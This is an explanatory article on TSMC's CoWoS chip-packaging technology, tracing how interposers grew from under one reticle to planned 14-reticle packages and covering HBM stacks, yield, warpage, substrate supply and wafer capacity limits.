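# TSMC's plan for larger CoWoS packages with more high-bandwidth memory

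## What a CoWoS package is, and how it grew to 3.3 reticles by 2023

CoWoS (Chip on Wafer on Substrate) is a chip-packaging technology from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). It places processor chips and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) side by side on one finely wired layer, and Nvidia, AMD and others use it for their AI processors. TSMC measures the size of these packages in reticles. One reticle is the largest area that a chipmaking tool can print in a single exposure. As of December 2026, TSMC makes 5.5-reticle packages in volume, with yields (the share that work) above 98%, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026). TSMC (2026) plans a 14-reticle version for 2028. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reported in September that CoWoS capacity was still short of demand.

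### The reticle limit

A lithography tool uses light to project a circuit pattern from a plate called a mask onto a silicon wafer, shrinking the image on the way. The *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i*, made by ASML, the Dutch company that supplies most of these tools, shrinks the image by a factor of four and covers at most 26 by 33 mm of the wafer in one exposure. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D*, which uses extreme ultraviolet light to print finer patterns, has the same maximum field. The pattern for a full field therefore takes up 104 by 132 mm of the mask. This leaves little room to spare, because the industry's standard masks are 6 inches (152 mm) square (van Gerven, 2024, *ASML throws weight behind bigger EUV masks*).

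The field measures 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm². This area is called the reticle limit ("reticle" is another word for the mask). The scanner prints the same pattern in field after field across the wafer, and a saw then cuts the wafer into dies, each a single piece of silicon. A die that has to fit inside one field can't be larger than 858 mm², and many data-center processors are already close to that size, according to TechSpot. The newest scanners, ASML's High-NA tools, print finer detail but lower the limit, because each exposure covers only 26 by 16.5 mm, half the usual area.

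A designer who wants more transistors than fit in 858 mm² must therefore divide the processor among several dies. Parts that gain little from the newest manufacturing process, such as analog circuits, can then be made on an older, cheaper one. But signals that used to stay within one die now have to cross between dies, and the processor also has to exchange data with its memory.

Memory traffic was the problem that led TSMC to CoWoS. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Shang-Yi Chiang* (2022), Chiang, a former head of research and development at TSMC, describes an Nvidia graphics processor that drove eight memory chips on a circuit board. The board's metal lines had a pitch (the distance from one line to the next) of 110 micrometers (µm). At that spacing, the lines took up so much room that the memory had to sit far from the processor. A colleague's simulation, run at Chiang's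 request, showed a loss of about 30% in speed and 60% in power. Lines on silicon could be about a thousand times finer, so replacing the board with silicon would let the processor and memory sit next to each other. By Chiang's account, the gain was worth almost two generations of chip technology. The percentages are rough because he was recalling an internal simulation from around 2009, but the reasoning is sound, since short wires need a smaller voltage swing to carry the same signal.

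### From the dies down to the board

The top layer of a CoWoS package holds the processor dies and the HBM stacks, which are piles of memory dies. They sit on the interposer, a thin layer that carries the fine wiring between them. TSMC measures the interposer's area in reticles. In the original design, the interposer is a single piece of silicon that contains wiring, capacitors that steady the supply voltage, and vertical copper connections called through-silicon vias, but no transistors. The interposer sits on the package substrate, a larger board with coarser wiring, usually made of organic material. The substrate sits on the circuit board, which brings in power and connects the package to the rest of the machine.

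Each layer of joints in a CoWoS package is more widely spaced than the one above it, which lets the package connect the fine contacts of a chip to the coarser contacts of a board. The dies rest on microbumps 30 to 60 µm apart, according to *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2023), a paper by TSMC engineers. The solder bumps between the interposer and the substrate are larger. *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology* (Yahyaei, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a spacing of 250 µm for them in its model of a CoWoS package. The solder balls under the substrate can be a millimeter apart, as in a test package built at TSMC and described in *Supercarrier Redistribution Layers to Realize Ultra Large 2.5D Wafer Scale Packaging* (Hou, Lee and colleagues).

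CoWoS stands for "chip on wafer on substrate", which is the order of assembly. TSMC first makes many interposers on one wafer. It bonds tested processor dies and HBM stacks to the uncut wafer, then cuts the wafer into modules and mounts each one on its substrate. Testing the dies beforehand keeps bad ones out, but a fault that arises after bonding is expensive because it can ruin every die and memory stack on the module, and a larger package contains more of them.

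HBM depends on the interposer more than the processor dies do, because each stack gets its speed from over a thousand data connections working in parallel. A package with eight stacks needs eight such sets of connections. Yu (2021), in *TSMC Packaging Technologies for Chiplets and 3D*, gives 10 µm lines with 10 µm gaps for a conventional package that joins several chips on a substrate. A thousand of those lines side by side would take up 20 mm. The finest silicon wiring that Hu and colleagues describe has lines and gaps of 0.8 µm, so a thousand lines fit into 1.6 mm, less than a twelfth of the width. Real designs spread the lines over several layers and put shielding between them, so these widths are useful only for comparing the two kinds of wiring.

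### Stitching, and how silicon bridges avoid it

TSMC prints the interposer with the same kind of scanner as the dies, so each exposure has the same area limit. To exceed it, TSMC stitches exposures together, printing adjoining fields with different masks and aligning them so that the wires of one field run into the wires of the next. Stitching suits an interposer better than a processor because an interposer has comparatively wide wires and no transistors. TSMC calls the version with one solid silicon interposer CoWoS-S. Hu and colleagues report that it reached about 2,500 mm², or three reticles, using four masks. They define a reticle as 25.52 by 32.52 mm, about 830 mm², slightly less than the scanner's full field.

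Hu and colleagues write that beyond four masks, the extra exposures slow production badly and the errors where fields meet become hard to control. Larger interposers are also more likely to contain defects. If 95% of one-reticle interposers were free of defects (an example, not a TSMC figure) and defects fell at random, the share would drop to 84% at 3.3 reticles (0.95 to the power of 3.3) and 75% at 5.5. Fewer large interposers also fit on a wafer. Hu and colleagues still considered four reticles possible for CoWoS-S, though "extremely challenging". According to *CoWoS®*, TSMC's page on the technology, CoWoS-S goes up to only 3.3 reticles, and larger packages should use another version.

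The version for the largest AI processors is CoWoS-L, which replaces the one big piece of silicon with many small ones. TSMC forms copper posts on a temporary carrier wafer, then places small silicon dies that have passed testing among the posts. It fills the gaps with molding compound, polishes the surface level, and adds a layer of copper wiring on top. TSMC then mounts the processor dies and HBM stacks, and afterwards adds a second wiring layer and solder bumps to the underside. The small silicon dies act as bridges that carry the dense wiring between one die and the next, while the copper posts provide a direct vertical path from the substrate.

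A bridge is much smaller than one exposure, so it needs no stitching, and a defective one wastes only a sliver of silicon instead of a whole interposer. Hu and colleagues explain that yield limits the capacitors to about 300 mm² on any single piece of silicon, but an interposer with many bridges can combine the capacitance of all of them. The drawback is a more complicated structure, in which silicon, copper and molding compound expand by different amounts when heated.

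Hu and colleagues tested the design on an interposer of 43 by 58 mm with more than ten bridges, three processor dies and eight HBM stacks. It survived 1,500 temperature cycles between −40 and 125 °C with no significant change in electrical resistance. At about 2,500 mm², the interposer was no larger than those CoWoS-S already allowed, so the test was evidence that bridges could replace solid silicon, but not yet that they made larger interposers possible. At the same conference, Hou and colleagues presented a 4.8-reticle mechanical sample with 18 bridges and room for 12 HBM stacks, made to check that such a package could be assembled and would stay flat enough. TSMC began volume production of CoWoS-L in 2024, at 3.5 reticles.

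A third version, CoWoS-R, has an interposer of polymer and copper without silicon bridges, which according to SemiWiki trades wiring density for lower cost.

### From Xilinx to eight memory stacks

Chiang had retired from TSMC in 2006. Morris Chang, the company's founder, returned as chief executive in 2009 and soon called him back. Chiang told the Computer History Museum that he asked for 400 engineers and $100 million of equipment to develop advanced packaging, and that Chang agreed at once. Finding customers was harder. Nvidia, whose memory problem had prompted the idea, liked it but did not buy it. One of its executives complained that TSMC wanted a 30% margin when ordinary packaging firms accepted 5%. Chiang later came to think that the risk also put customers off, since a customer whose product depended on an untried technology could lose everything if it failed.

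The only customer was Xilinx, a maker of programmable logic chips, which ordered 50 wafers a month. "I became a joke in the company," Chiang recalled. Xilinx wanted to join four dies so that they would work as one very large chip, and did not use CoWoS for memory. Semiconductor Digest's *IFTLE 73* (2011) describes the interposer as 25 by 31 mm and 100 µm thick, with about 10,000 connections between the dies. Its area of 775 mm² fits inside a single exposure, so this first product needed no stitching.

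CoWoS still nearly failed in a crisis over the thin interposer, which former TSMC packaging executive Shin-Puu Jeng recently recalled. The headline of *Behind CoWoS (part 1)* (Ho, 2026) gives the yield as 0%. Jeng says the crisis forced TSMC and Xilinx into the innovations that later packaging built on. TSMC now dates volume production to 2012, but TSMC (2013) and Xilinx announced that the first two products had been in volume production since early 2013.

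Price kept other customers away. A Qualcomm executive told Chiang that he would pay one cent per square millimeter, but CoWoS cost TSMC seven. At those rates, an interposer the size of Xilinx's would cost TSMC about $54, and the executive would pay about $8. TSMC developed a cheaper and less capable package, InFO, which won over Apple. CoWoS did not catch on more widely until AI processors, for which memory speed was worth the money. TSMC lists Nvidia's Tesla GP100 among its CoWoS customers' products for 2016, and interposers grew quickly in size from then on.

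| Year | Interposer | HBM stacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 0.9 reticles (775 mm²) | none | Semiconductor Digest |
| 2016 | 1.5 reticles (about 1,250 mm²) | 4 | TechPowerUp |
| 2019 | 2 reticles (up to 1,700 mm²) | 6 | TSMC |
| 2021 | 3 reticles (about 2,500 mm²) | 8 | Yu |
| about 2023 | 3.3 reticles (about 2,700 mm²) | 8 | TSMC |

Between 2016 and 2021, the interposer's area and the number of memory stacks both doubled, but memory capacity grew much faster. The slides by Yu, who had run the CoWoS program under Chiang, list 16 GB for four stacks, 48 GB for six and 128 GB for eight. Of that eightfold increase, a factor of two came from the larger interposer, which held twice as many stacks, and a factor of four came from the capacity of each stack, which rose from 4 GB to 16 GB. Hou and colleagues instead list 32 GB for four stacks, or 8 GB per stack. By their figures, capacity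 per stack only doubled, so it contributed as much to the increase as the larger interposer did.

TSMC also kept to its size plans in these years. It said in its annual report for 2019 that it was developing a fifth generation of CoWoS, of up to 2,400 mm², and the version it qualified in 2021 was slightly larger.

The date of the last step in the table is approximate. In their 2023 papers, TSMC's engineers still gave three reticles as the largest qualified size, but TSMC wrote in its annual report for 2024 that silicon interposers had grown from 1.0 to 3.3 reticles over the past decade. If a reticle is the scanner's full field of 858 mm², 3.3 reticles is 2,831 mm². With TSMC's figure of 830 mm² per reticle, it is 2,739 mm², which TSMC rounds to 2,700. The choice of reticle area makes a difference of about 3% in every conversion to square millimeters. LaPedus reports in *5 Takeaways From TSMC’s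 Technology Symposium* that a package of this size can hold two processors and eight HBM stacks on a substrate 80 mm square. An interposer of 2,831 mm² covers about 44% of that substrate.

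## The size targets TSMC set from 2024 to 2026

In April 2024, at its annual North America Technology Symposium, TSMC announced two packages larger than the 3.3-reticle ones it was then making. *TSMC Readies 8x Reticle Super Carrier Interposer For Next-Gen Chips* (Shilov, 2024) describes a 5.5-reticle package with up to 12 HBM stacks, planned for 2026, and an 8-reticle package with 12 stacks, planned for 2027. TSMC expected the 5.5-reticle package to have more than 3.5 times the computing performance of existing ones, and the 8-reticle package more than seven times. The interposers would be only 1.7 and 2.4 times as large, so much of the gain had to come from better chips.

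The 5.5-reticle target was slightly smaller than the 6-reticle package TSMC had announced in 2023, according to Shilov in *TSMC to build massive chips twice the size of today's largest*.

### From 8 reticles to 9.5 within a year

TSMC raised the 2027 target twice in the following twelve months. At a European forum in November 2024, it announced 9 reticles with 12 or more stacks of HBM4, the memory generation after HBM3. TrendForce's *TSMC on Track to Qualify Ultra-Large CoWoS with 9x Reticle Sizes* (2024) gives 2027 as the year for qualification, in which a manufacturer shows through reliability tests, such as repeated heating and cooling, that a process meets its requirements. Volume production, the regular manufacture of packages for customers, can start some time later. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC 'Super Carrier' CoWoS interposer gets bigger* therefore gives 2027 or 2028 as the expected date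 for the first processors of this size.

In April 2025, TSMC (2025) announced that it would bring a 9.5-reticle package with "12 HBM stacks or more" to volume production in 2027. It had previously promised only qualification for that year, and the move to production was a bigger change than the extra half reticle. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC mulls massive 1000W-class multi-chiplet processors* suggests that customers had asked for the larger size.

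### The 2026 plan

In its annual report for 2025, TSMC wrote that the 5.5-reticle package would finish qualification in 2026 and that development of the 9.5-reticle one was "making good progress". TSMC was producing the 5.5-reticle package, as it had planned two years earlier, by the April 2026 symposium, where it announced a 14-reticle package for 2028, with about 10 large compute dies and 20 HBM stacks, and a larger one for 2029. The 2029 package will hold up to 24 stacks, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026*.

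| Announced | Reticles | Area (mm²) | HBM stacks | Target or status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 5.5 | 4,719 | up to 12 | launch in 2026 |
| April 2024 | 8 or more | 6,864 or more | 12 | launch in 2027 |
| November 2024 | 9 | 7,722 | 12 or more | qualification in 2027 |
| April 2025 | 9.5 | 8,151 | 12 or more | volume production in 2027 |
| April 2026 | 5.5 | 4,719 | up to 12 | in production |
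| April 2026 | 9.5 | 8,151 | 12 | 2027 |
| April 2026 | 14 | 12,012 | 20 | production in 2028 |
| April 2026 | more than 14 | more than 12,012 | up to 24 | 2029 |

The areas in the table assume a reticle of 858 mm². With TSMC's figure of 830 mm², the 9.5-reticle package comes to 7,885 mm², the area Tom's Hardware gave in 2025.

TSMC's April 2026 press release omits the 9.5-reticle package, but the company's symposium slides that month still listed it for 2027 with 12 stacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*. Published accounts of TSMC's talks in May and August go straight from 5.5 reticles to 14. These omissions are only weak evidence that the plan changed, since TSMC had good reason to talk about the larger package instead. The April slides are the latest of these sources to commit to a date for the 9.5-reticle package.

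The sources also disagree about the memory in the 2027 package. Tom's Hardware listed 12 stacks of HBM4 in 2025, but 12 of HBM5 in its article on the 2026 slides. Shilov's 2024 article lists HBM4E, an improved HBM4, in a subheading. TSMC did not name a generation in its 2025 press release. HBM5 seems the least likely of the three, because it would mean skipping HBM4E within a year of the first 5.5-reticle packages, which use HBM3E or HBM4. The memory generation affects the package's memory speed and capacity, but not the number of stacks.

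The plan now calls for a new size every year, whereas the 5.5-reticle package took from 2024 to 2026 to go from development to production. TrendForce reports that Jun He, TSMC's vice president for advanced packaging, said in August 2026 that the company had cut development from about two years per generation to one. He credited earlier work with suppliers and testing of whole systems. TSMC now intends to publish the conditions a new package must meet six quarters before production, so that suppliers can comment and develop their parts in parallel. For a package due in 2028, it would publish them between the third quarter of 2026 and the second quarter of 2027. The interposer grows by 73% from 5.5 to 9.5 reticles, and by 47% from 9.5 to 14.

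Intel has a similar plan for EMIB-T, its competing packaging technology. TrendForce reports that Intel is targeting more than 8 reticles in 2026 and more than 12 by 2028.

### What the 98% yield covers

The best evidence that TSMC can build very large packages is its yield at 5.5 reticles. *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium* (Chang and Chao, 2026) reports that Yuan Li-pen, a TSMC vice president, put this yield above 98% in May 2026. In August, Jun He said that the yield held across several customers' AI products and reached 99% for some. The range of products makes the figure more convincing, because a single product might have been easy to assemble.

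These accounts do not define the yield. A packaging yield normally excludes processor dies and memory stacks that failed their own tests before assembly, so it doesn't measure all the silicon that TSMC and the memory makers discard. Even a 2% loss is expensive at this size. Out of 1,000 packages with 12 stacks each, 20 would fail, wasting 240 memory stacks and all the processor dies in those packages. At a 99% yield, the loss would be half as large.

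Chang and Chao mention reports that Intel's EMIB-T has a yield of about 90%. If both companies count yield the same way, Intel loses about five times as large a share of its packages as TSMC does, but the reported figures may cover different package sizes and stages of production.

The 98% yield applies only to the 5.5-reticle size. TSMC does not plan volume production at 9.5 reticles until 2027, so there is no production yield for that size yet. A larger package has more dies and joints that can fail, and it bends more.

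### Why memory grows more slowly than the package

A 3.3-reticle package with eight memory stacks has about 2.4 stacks per reticle. The ratio falls to 2.2 at 5.5 reticles and, if the 9.5-reticle package has 12 stacks, to 1.3 at that size. It then rises slightly to 1.4 at 14 reticles. Between 3.3 and 14 reticles, the interposer grows 4.2-fold, but the number of stacks grows only 2.5-fold.

Most of the remaining area goes to processor dies. The 8-reticle package in the 2024 plan had 2,145 mm² more interposer than the 5.5-reticle one, but no more memory stacks. TSMC's example design for the 8-reticle package had four stacked processors, 12 stacks of HBM4 and additional input/output dies, which handle signals entering and leaving the package. The stacked processors use SoIC (System on Integrated Chips), TSMC's technology for bonding one die on top of another. According to TechPowerUp, Jun He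 said at a conference in Taiwan later in 2024 that the 2027 package would have eight processor dies and 12 HBM4 stacks. The two descriptions agree if each of the four stacked processors contains two dies.

The same explanation may account for the different die counts reported for the 14-reticle package. TSMC gives about 10 large compute dies, while Tom's Hardware, writing about the slides, gives 20 stacked ones. Twenty full-reticle dies would not fit side by side on 14 reticles, but ten stacked pairs would. TSMC may therefore be counting positions on the interposer, while Tom's Hardware may be counting individual dies. However, TSMC doesn't mention stacking in its press release on this package, so the 10 could also be single dies.

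If each of the ten processor positions takes up a full reticle, processors cover about 71% of the interposer, leaving four reticles for the 20 memory stacks, the input/output dies and the gaps between them. In a 3.3-reticle package with two full-size processors and eight stacks, processors cover about 61%. The larger package has two memory stacks per processor position, down from four in the smaller one.

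Part of the reason is probably geometric. Designers usually line up the memory stacks along the processors' outer edges to keep the memory close. If a square interposer grows 4.2-fold in area, its sides only double in length. Designers can fill the middle with more processors, but memory placed there would take space from them.

### The 48-fold and 34-fold claims

Nenni (2026), in *TSMC Technology Symposium 2026 Overview*, reports that TSMC plans to increase the number of compute transistors in one package up to 48-fold between 2024 and 2029, and memory bandwidth (the amount of data the memory can transfer per second) 34-fold.

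The 48-fold figure compares a 2024 package with two compute dies to a 2029 package with 24, or 12 times as many. TSMC multiplies that by four because the newer dies use its A14 process, which fits about four times as many transistors into the same area as the N7 process used for the older dies. If the 24 dies are stacked in pairs, the factor of 12 comes from having six times as many positions on the interposer and two dies at each position instead of one.

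Using N7 as the starting point makes the increase look larger than it is. Tom's Hardware points out that the leading two-die processors of 2024 rarely used N7, and that even Nvidia, which it calls cautious, had chosen the newer 4NP process. Starting from a denser process would bring the density factor below four, but the factor of 12, which accounts for most of the increase, would stay the same. Newer processes now add little density by themselves. A14 is about 20% denser than its predecessor, N2, and A13, due in 2029, saves only another 6% of area.

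The doubling from stacked dies is the least certain part. Tom's Hardware warns that the bottom die may overheat and that the top die may not get enough power. Many designers therefore use the bottom die for cache, a small, fast memory that produces less heat than computing circuits. AMD does this in some Zen 5 processors. If only one die in each pair did the computing, the increase would be 24-fold instead of 48-fold.

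In its annual report for 2025, TSMC calls heat inside stacked chips "a critical issue" and describes an experimental remedy, a film of aluminum nitride less than 500 nanometers thick that conducts heat well. The film reached a conductivity of up to 100 watts per meter-kelvin through its thickness but only 30 along its surface, so it would be better at passing heat upward than at spreading it sideways. For the power supply, TSMC announced a voltage regulator in 2025 that goes inside the package and delivers five times as much power per unit of area as a separate chip on the circuit board.

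The schedule is also tight. TSMC expects to start stacking A14 dies on top of each other in 2029, the same year as the package that is supposed to hold 24 of them. A delay in either the stacking or the interposer would delay the 48-fold increase.

Faster memory contributes much more to the planned growth in bandwidth than the larger interposer does. TSMC compares eight HBM3 stacks in 2024 with 24 HBM5E stacks in 2029. The larger interposer makes room for three times as many stacks, but to reach TSMC's bandwidth target, each stack must also become about 11 times as fast.

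A stack's bandwidth is the number of its data connections multiplied by the speed of each, and TSMC expects both to rise. If the number of connections quadrupled, each would still have to become 2.8 times as fast. Much of the extra speed is to come from the base die, the bottom layer of an HBM stack, which connects the memory to the processor. TSMC offers base dies for HBM4 on its own N12 and N3 processes, and told Tom's Hardware that advanced logic would push speeds "well beyond 10 Gb/s per pin". Better wiring in the interposer also lets the signals run faster.

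With 48 times as many transistors and 34 times the bandwidth, a package would have about 29% less bandwidth per transistor than in 2024, which implies that memory will fall behind computing. But if only half of the stacked dies did the computing, each transistor used for computing would have about 42% more. Both figures depend on HBM5E arriving on time and at the speed TSMC assumes. Tom's Hardware expects such a package to cost about ten times as much as a high-end one from the mid-2020s.

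### SoW-X, the step above CoWoS

For customers who need more than the largest CoWoS package, TSMC is developing SoW-X (System-on-Wafer), which joins processors and memory across most of a wafer. It covers about 40 reticles, nearly three times the area of the 14-reticle package. According to TrendForce, it can hold up to 64 HBM stacks and 16 CoWoS modules. That is about 1.6 stacks per reticle, slightly more than in the 14-reticle package.

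TSMC has made a simpler version, SoW-P, which contains processors but no HBM, since 2024. According to SemiWiki, TSMC builds SoW-P by placing the chips first and then forming the wiring that connects them. For SoW-X, TSMC makes a wafer-sized interposer first and then adds the chips, as it does with CoWoS. This order suits a system full of expensive memory because TSMC can find faults in the wiring before it attaches any chips.

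Descriptions of SoW-X's size and performance vary. Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president at TSMC, said in June 2026 that wafer-level integration could join 58 large, reticle-sized dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says panel packaging won't replace CoWoS anytime soon* (2026). That many dies would not fit side by side in an area of 40 reticles, so Zhang may have been counting stacked dies or describing a larger layout. In its press release, TSMC claimed 40 times the computing power of a current CoWoS package for SoW-X, but Tom's Hardware applied that figure to the 9.5-reticle package in 2025.

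TSMC has also delayed SoW-X, its advanced wafer-scale system. UCLA CHIPS's *Expect a Wave of Wafer-Scale Computers* lists the system for 2027, and TSMC confirmed that year for volume production in April 2025. A year later, TSMC moved the date to 2029, the same year the CoWoS package with 24 memory stacks is due. Silicon Semiconductor's *Unleashing the intelligence revolution* (2026) describes SoW-X as meant for the most demanding AI training.

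## What limits package size: bending, substrates and the round wafer

A CoWoS package bends as its temperature changes, and a larger package bends more. It also needs a larger substrate and a larger interposer, which takes up more of the round wafer that TSMC makes it on. These problems grow as TSMC moves from 5.5 reticles, the size now in production, to the 14 planned for 2028.

### Why large packages bend

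Silicon expands by 2.8 parts per million per degree Celsius, and copper by 17, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Controlling Warpage In Advanced Packages*. FR4, the mixture of resin and glass fiber in ordinary circuit boards, expands by 14 to 17. The organic substrate under a CoWoS interposer is made of similar materials, so it expands much more than silicon.

TSMC joins the interposer to the substrate by heating them until the solder between them melts, then letting them cool. The solder hardens and holds the two surfaces together. As cooling continues, the substrate shrinks more than the silicon, which makes the bottom of the package shorter than the top. The package then arches, with its edges lower than its middle, and engineers call this bending warpage.

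If the solder did not hold the two layers together, they would end up different in length by this amount:

difference in length = difference in expansion coefficients × temperature change × original length

A square 5.5-reticle interposer has sides of about 69 mm. If it cools by 200 °C on a substrate that expands by 14 parts per million per degree, compared with 2.8 for silicon, the difference in contraction is (14 − 2.8) × 10⁻⁶ × 200 × 69 mm, or about 0.15 mm. Half of that falls at each edge, so the outermost joints are about 77 µm out of line. For a square 14-reticle interposer, with sides of 110 mm, they are about 123 µm out of line. Real mismatches are probably smaller, because substrate makers choose materials that expand less than FR4, and the copper and molding compound in a CoWoS-L interposer expand more than silicon. But the movement still grows in proportion to the distance from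 the center, as *ZettaLith* (2025), a design study for a very large AI processor, points out, so it is greatest at the corner joints.

The height of the arch, or bow, grows faster than the mismatch. For a gentle curve, the bow equals the length squared, divided by eight times the radius of curvature. At the same curvature, lengthening a package from 80 to 120 mm multiplies the bow by 2.25, and lengthening it from 80 to 150 mm multiplies the bow by 3.5.

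Solder can only join two surfaces if it touches both while it is liquid. A bent package leaves joints open where it lifts away and can make neighboring joints run together where it presses down. *Warpage analysis of lidded flip chip CSP* describes both faults. The package goes through soldering again when a server maker attaches it to a circuit board at about 260 °C. Too much bending at that point leads to rework or scrap, according to *Importance of Integrated Electrical and Thermo Mechanical Co-optimization for Future Package Designs*. By then the package contains all its processors and memory.

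Hou and colleagues at TSMC wrote in 2023 that mounting the interposer on its substrate would become the bottleneck at five to six reticles, about the size the company now produces. At that size, the longer side reaches 75 to 85 mm. Their mechanical samples had six extra layers of copper wiring under the interposer, extending to the edges of the package. These layers absorbed some of the stress and allowed the joints to the substrate to be farther apart.

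The samples were 91 mm square. The 4.8-reticle sample, stiffened by a metal ring, bent by no more than 200 µm at room temperature and 120 µm at 240 °C. A smaller design, filled out with blank silicon and covered by a lid, bent by 65 µm at room temperature and about 150 µm at 240 °C. Hou and colleagues cut the samples open after six passes through soldering temperatures and found no defects at the cuts, but each of their longer reliability tests covered only one or two samples.

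If a 120 by 150 mm package had the same curvature at room temperature as the 4.8-reticle sample, its corner-to-corner bow would be about 450 µm, compared with 200 µm for the sample. To keep the bow at 200 µm, TSMC would have to make the larger package stiffer or match its materials better.

A substrate core that expands less, or thicker dies, can reduce bending. Chen and colleagues at the chipmaker NXP replaced a substrate's core (its stiff middle layer) with one that expanded only about 30% as much. On a package 21 mm square, this cut the unevenness at room temperature from 90 to 48 µm. Semiconductor Engineering describes a three-reticle module from Amkor, a packaging company, that bent about 50% more with dies 450 µm thick than with dies 650 µm thick.

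Simulation can guide these choices but can't yet replace measurement. Chen and colleagues simulated packages far smaller than TSMC's, and for most of the designs the predicted bending at room temperature was off by up to 50 µm. TSMC therefore probably has to build and measure test packages at every new size. This takes time, and its plan calls for a new size each year.

In a wafer-sized package, designers can replace some of the solder with spring-loaded pins, which tolerate bending. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *DarwinWafer*, mounted 64 chips on a 300 mm silicon interposer and used such pins to connect it to its circuit boards. The system used only about 100 W, though, and an AI processor of that size would need far more current through its pins.

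### Larger substrates

The substrate must grow with the interposer. Shilov gives the planned sizes for 5.5 and 8 reticles, and TechSpot gives the size for 9.5. The last column of the table compares the bow along the longest side with the bow of an 80 mm substrate of the same curvature.

| Interposer | Substrate | Substrate area | Relative bow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 reticles | 80 × 80 mm | 6,400 mm² | 1 |
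| 5.5 reticles | 100 × 100 mm | 10,000 mm² | 1.6 |
| 8 reticles | 120 × 120 mm | 14,400 mm² | 2.25 |
| 9.5 reticles | 120 × 150 mm | 18,000 mm² | 3.5 |

The interposer covers 44 to 48% of the substrate at each of these sizes. If a 14-reticle interposer covered 45%, its substrate would be about 163 mm square.

The 120 by 150 mm substrate covers 2.8 times as much of the circuit board as the 80 mm one, and the board has to stay flat over that whole area. Power is also harder to deliver to a wider package. A package that used 2,000 W at 0.8 V, for example, would draw 2,500 amperes, and some of that current would have to travel farther from the board's voltage regulators. TSMC's plan to put regulators inside the package would shorten the path.

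TSMC has tested cooling on a 3.3-reticle package with heaters in place of processors. *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026) reports that a conventional metal cold plate on a lidded package removed 1.9 to 2.3 kW, using 40 °C water at one to two liters per minute. Without the lid, it removed 2.5 to 3 kW. Pumping more than four liters per minute did not remove more heat, because the layer of heat-conducting material between the silicon and the cold plate had come to limit heat transfer.

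TSMC then formed tiny pillars on the backs of the dies and ran water directly over them. This removed 4 kW of heat at four liters per minute and 5.3 kW at eight. Bending is a problem here too, so TSMC had to develop new sealants to keep the water in as the package changes shape. The results suggest that cooling need not stop the plan, at least if customers accept water flowing over the silicon.

Substrate supply may be the harder problem. Large substrates have layers of ABF, an insulating film, on either side of a core that contains woven glass cloth. The glass limits how much the resin expands when heated, and cloth made from low-expansion glass brings the substrate's expansion closer to silicon's. Few companies make this cloth, and Nittobo of Japan is the main one. Few companies make large, many-layered substrates either, though Ibiden and Unimicron are among those that do. Larger substrates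 are also harder to make without defects, and Hou and colleagues were already concerned about yield above 70 mm square.

In August 2026, TSMC's Jun He said ABF substrates and memory were the main bottlenecks in AI hardware and that he expected substrates to stay scarce for several years, according to TrendForce. He added that buyers were turning to more suppliers, whose materials differ in stiffness and expansion. The shortage therefore also makes warpage harder to control.

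Nvidia announced new substrate agreements with Kinsus, a Taiwanese company, and Samsung Electro-Mechanics on November 17, 2026. Kinsus plans to expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia by more than 3.5 times. It expects to start production in the second half of 2027 and aims to have the additional capacity in place by the third quarter of 2028. Samsung Electro-Mechanics will add capacity and improve production at existing factories.

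Most of the Kinsus expansion will therefore come too late for the first 9.5-reticle packages, due in 2027. If capacity means area, and Nvidia moved from substrates of 100 by 100 mm to 120 by 150 mm, 3.5 times the capacity would also yield only about 1.9 times as many substrates.

### Fewer packages from each wafer

TSMC makes interposers on round wafers 300 mm across, and large squares fit badly into a circle. The table shows how many square interposers fit on a wafer if they lie in straight rows, with no allowance for saw cuts or an unusable rim.

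| Interposer | Side | Number per wafer | Share of wafer area used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 reticles | 53 mm | 18 | 72% |
| 5.5 reticles | 69 mm | 10 | 67% |
| 9.5 reticles | 90 mm | 5 | 58% |
| 14 reticles | 110 mm | 3 | 51% |

Going from 3.3 to 14 reticles makes the interposer 4.2 times as large but cuts the number per wafer by a factor of six. Real wafers hold fewer than calculated. TrendForce's *TSMC Advances Panel-Level Packaging, CoPoS Pilot Line Reportedly Set for June Completion* (2026) cites a Taiwanese newspaper report of seven per wafer, or in some cases only four, at sizes such as the 5.5 reticles it gives for Nvidia's Rubin processor. The interposers' rectangular shape and the wafer's unusable rim probably account for much of the difference.

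TSMC projects capacity growth of more than 80% a year through 2027 for both CoWoS and SoIC, its die-stacking technology. Jun He said in August that CoWoS capacity had nearly doubled in each of the past three years. Outside estimates for 2027 have risen during the year. In April, TrendForce's *TSMC Says CoWoS Offers Industry's Largest Packaging Amid Intel EMIB Rivalry* (2026) put capacity at 115,000 to 140,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and about 170,000 in 2027. By July, Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, had reported market talk of at least 200,000, although new equipment took at least seven to nine months to arrive. Even from the low end of the 2026 estimate, reaching 200,000 would be an increase of 74%, so growth in 2027 may fall short of 80% unless TSMC goes well beyond 200,000.

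Fewer large packages fit on each wafer, so package output can fall even when wafer output rises. Suppose TSMC processed 80% more wafers and switched all of them from 5.5-reticle to 9.5-reticle packages. By the ideal counts in the table, it would make 10% fewer packages, with 55% more interposer area in total. Customers would get more computing power overall, but in fewer and more expensive units. TSMC will keep making smaller packages too, so the shift will be more gradual than in this example.

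A larger package also has more chips that can fail during assembly. TSMC reports a 98% yield at 5.5 reticles. If that figure applied to a package with 14 chips, such as two processors and 12 memory stacks, and each chip failed independently, each attachment would succeed about 99.86% of the time. At that rate, a package with 30 chips, such as the 10 processors and 20 memory stacks planned for 14 reticles, would have a yield of about 96%.

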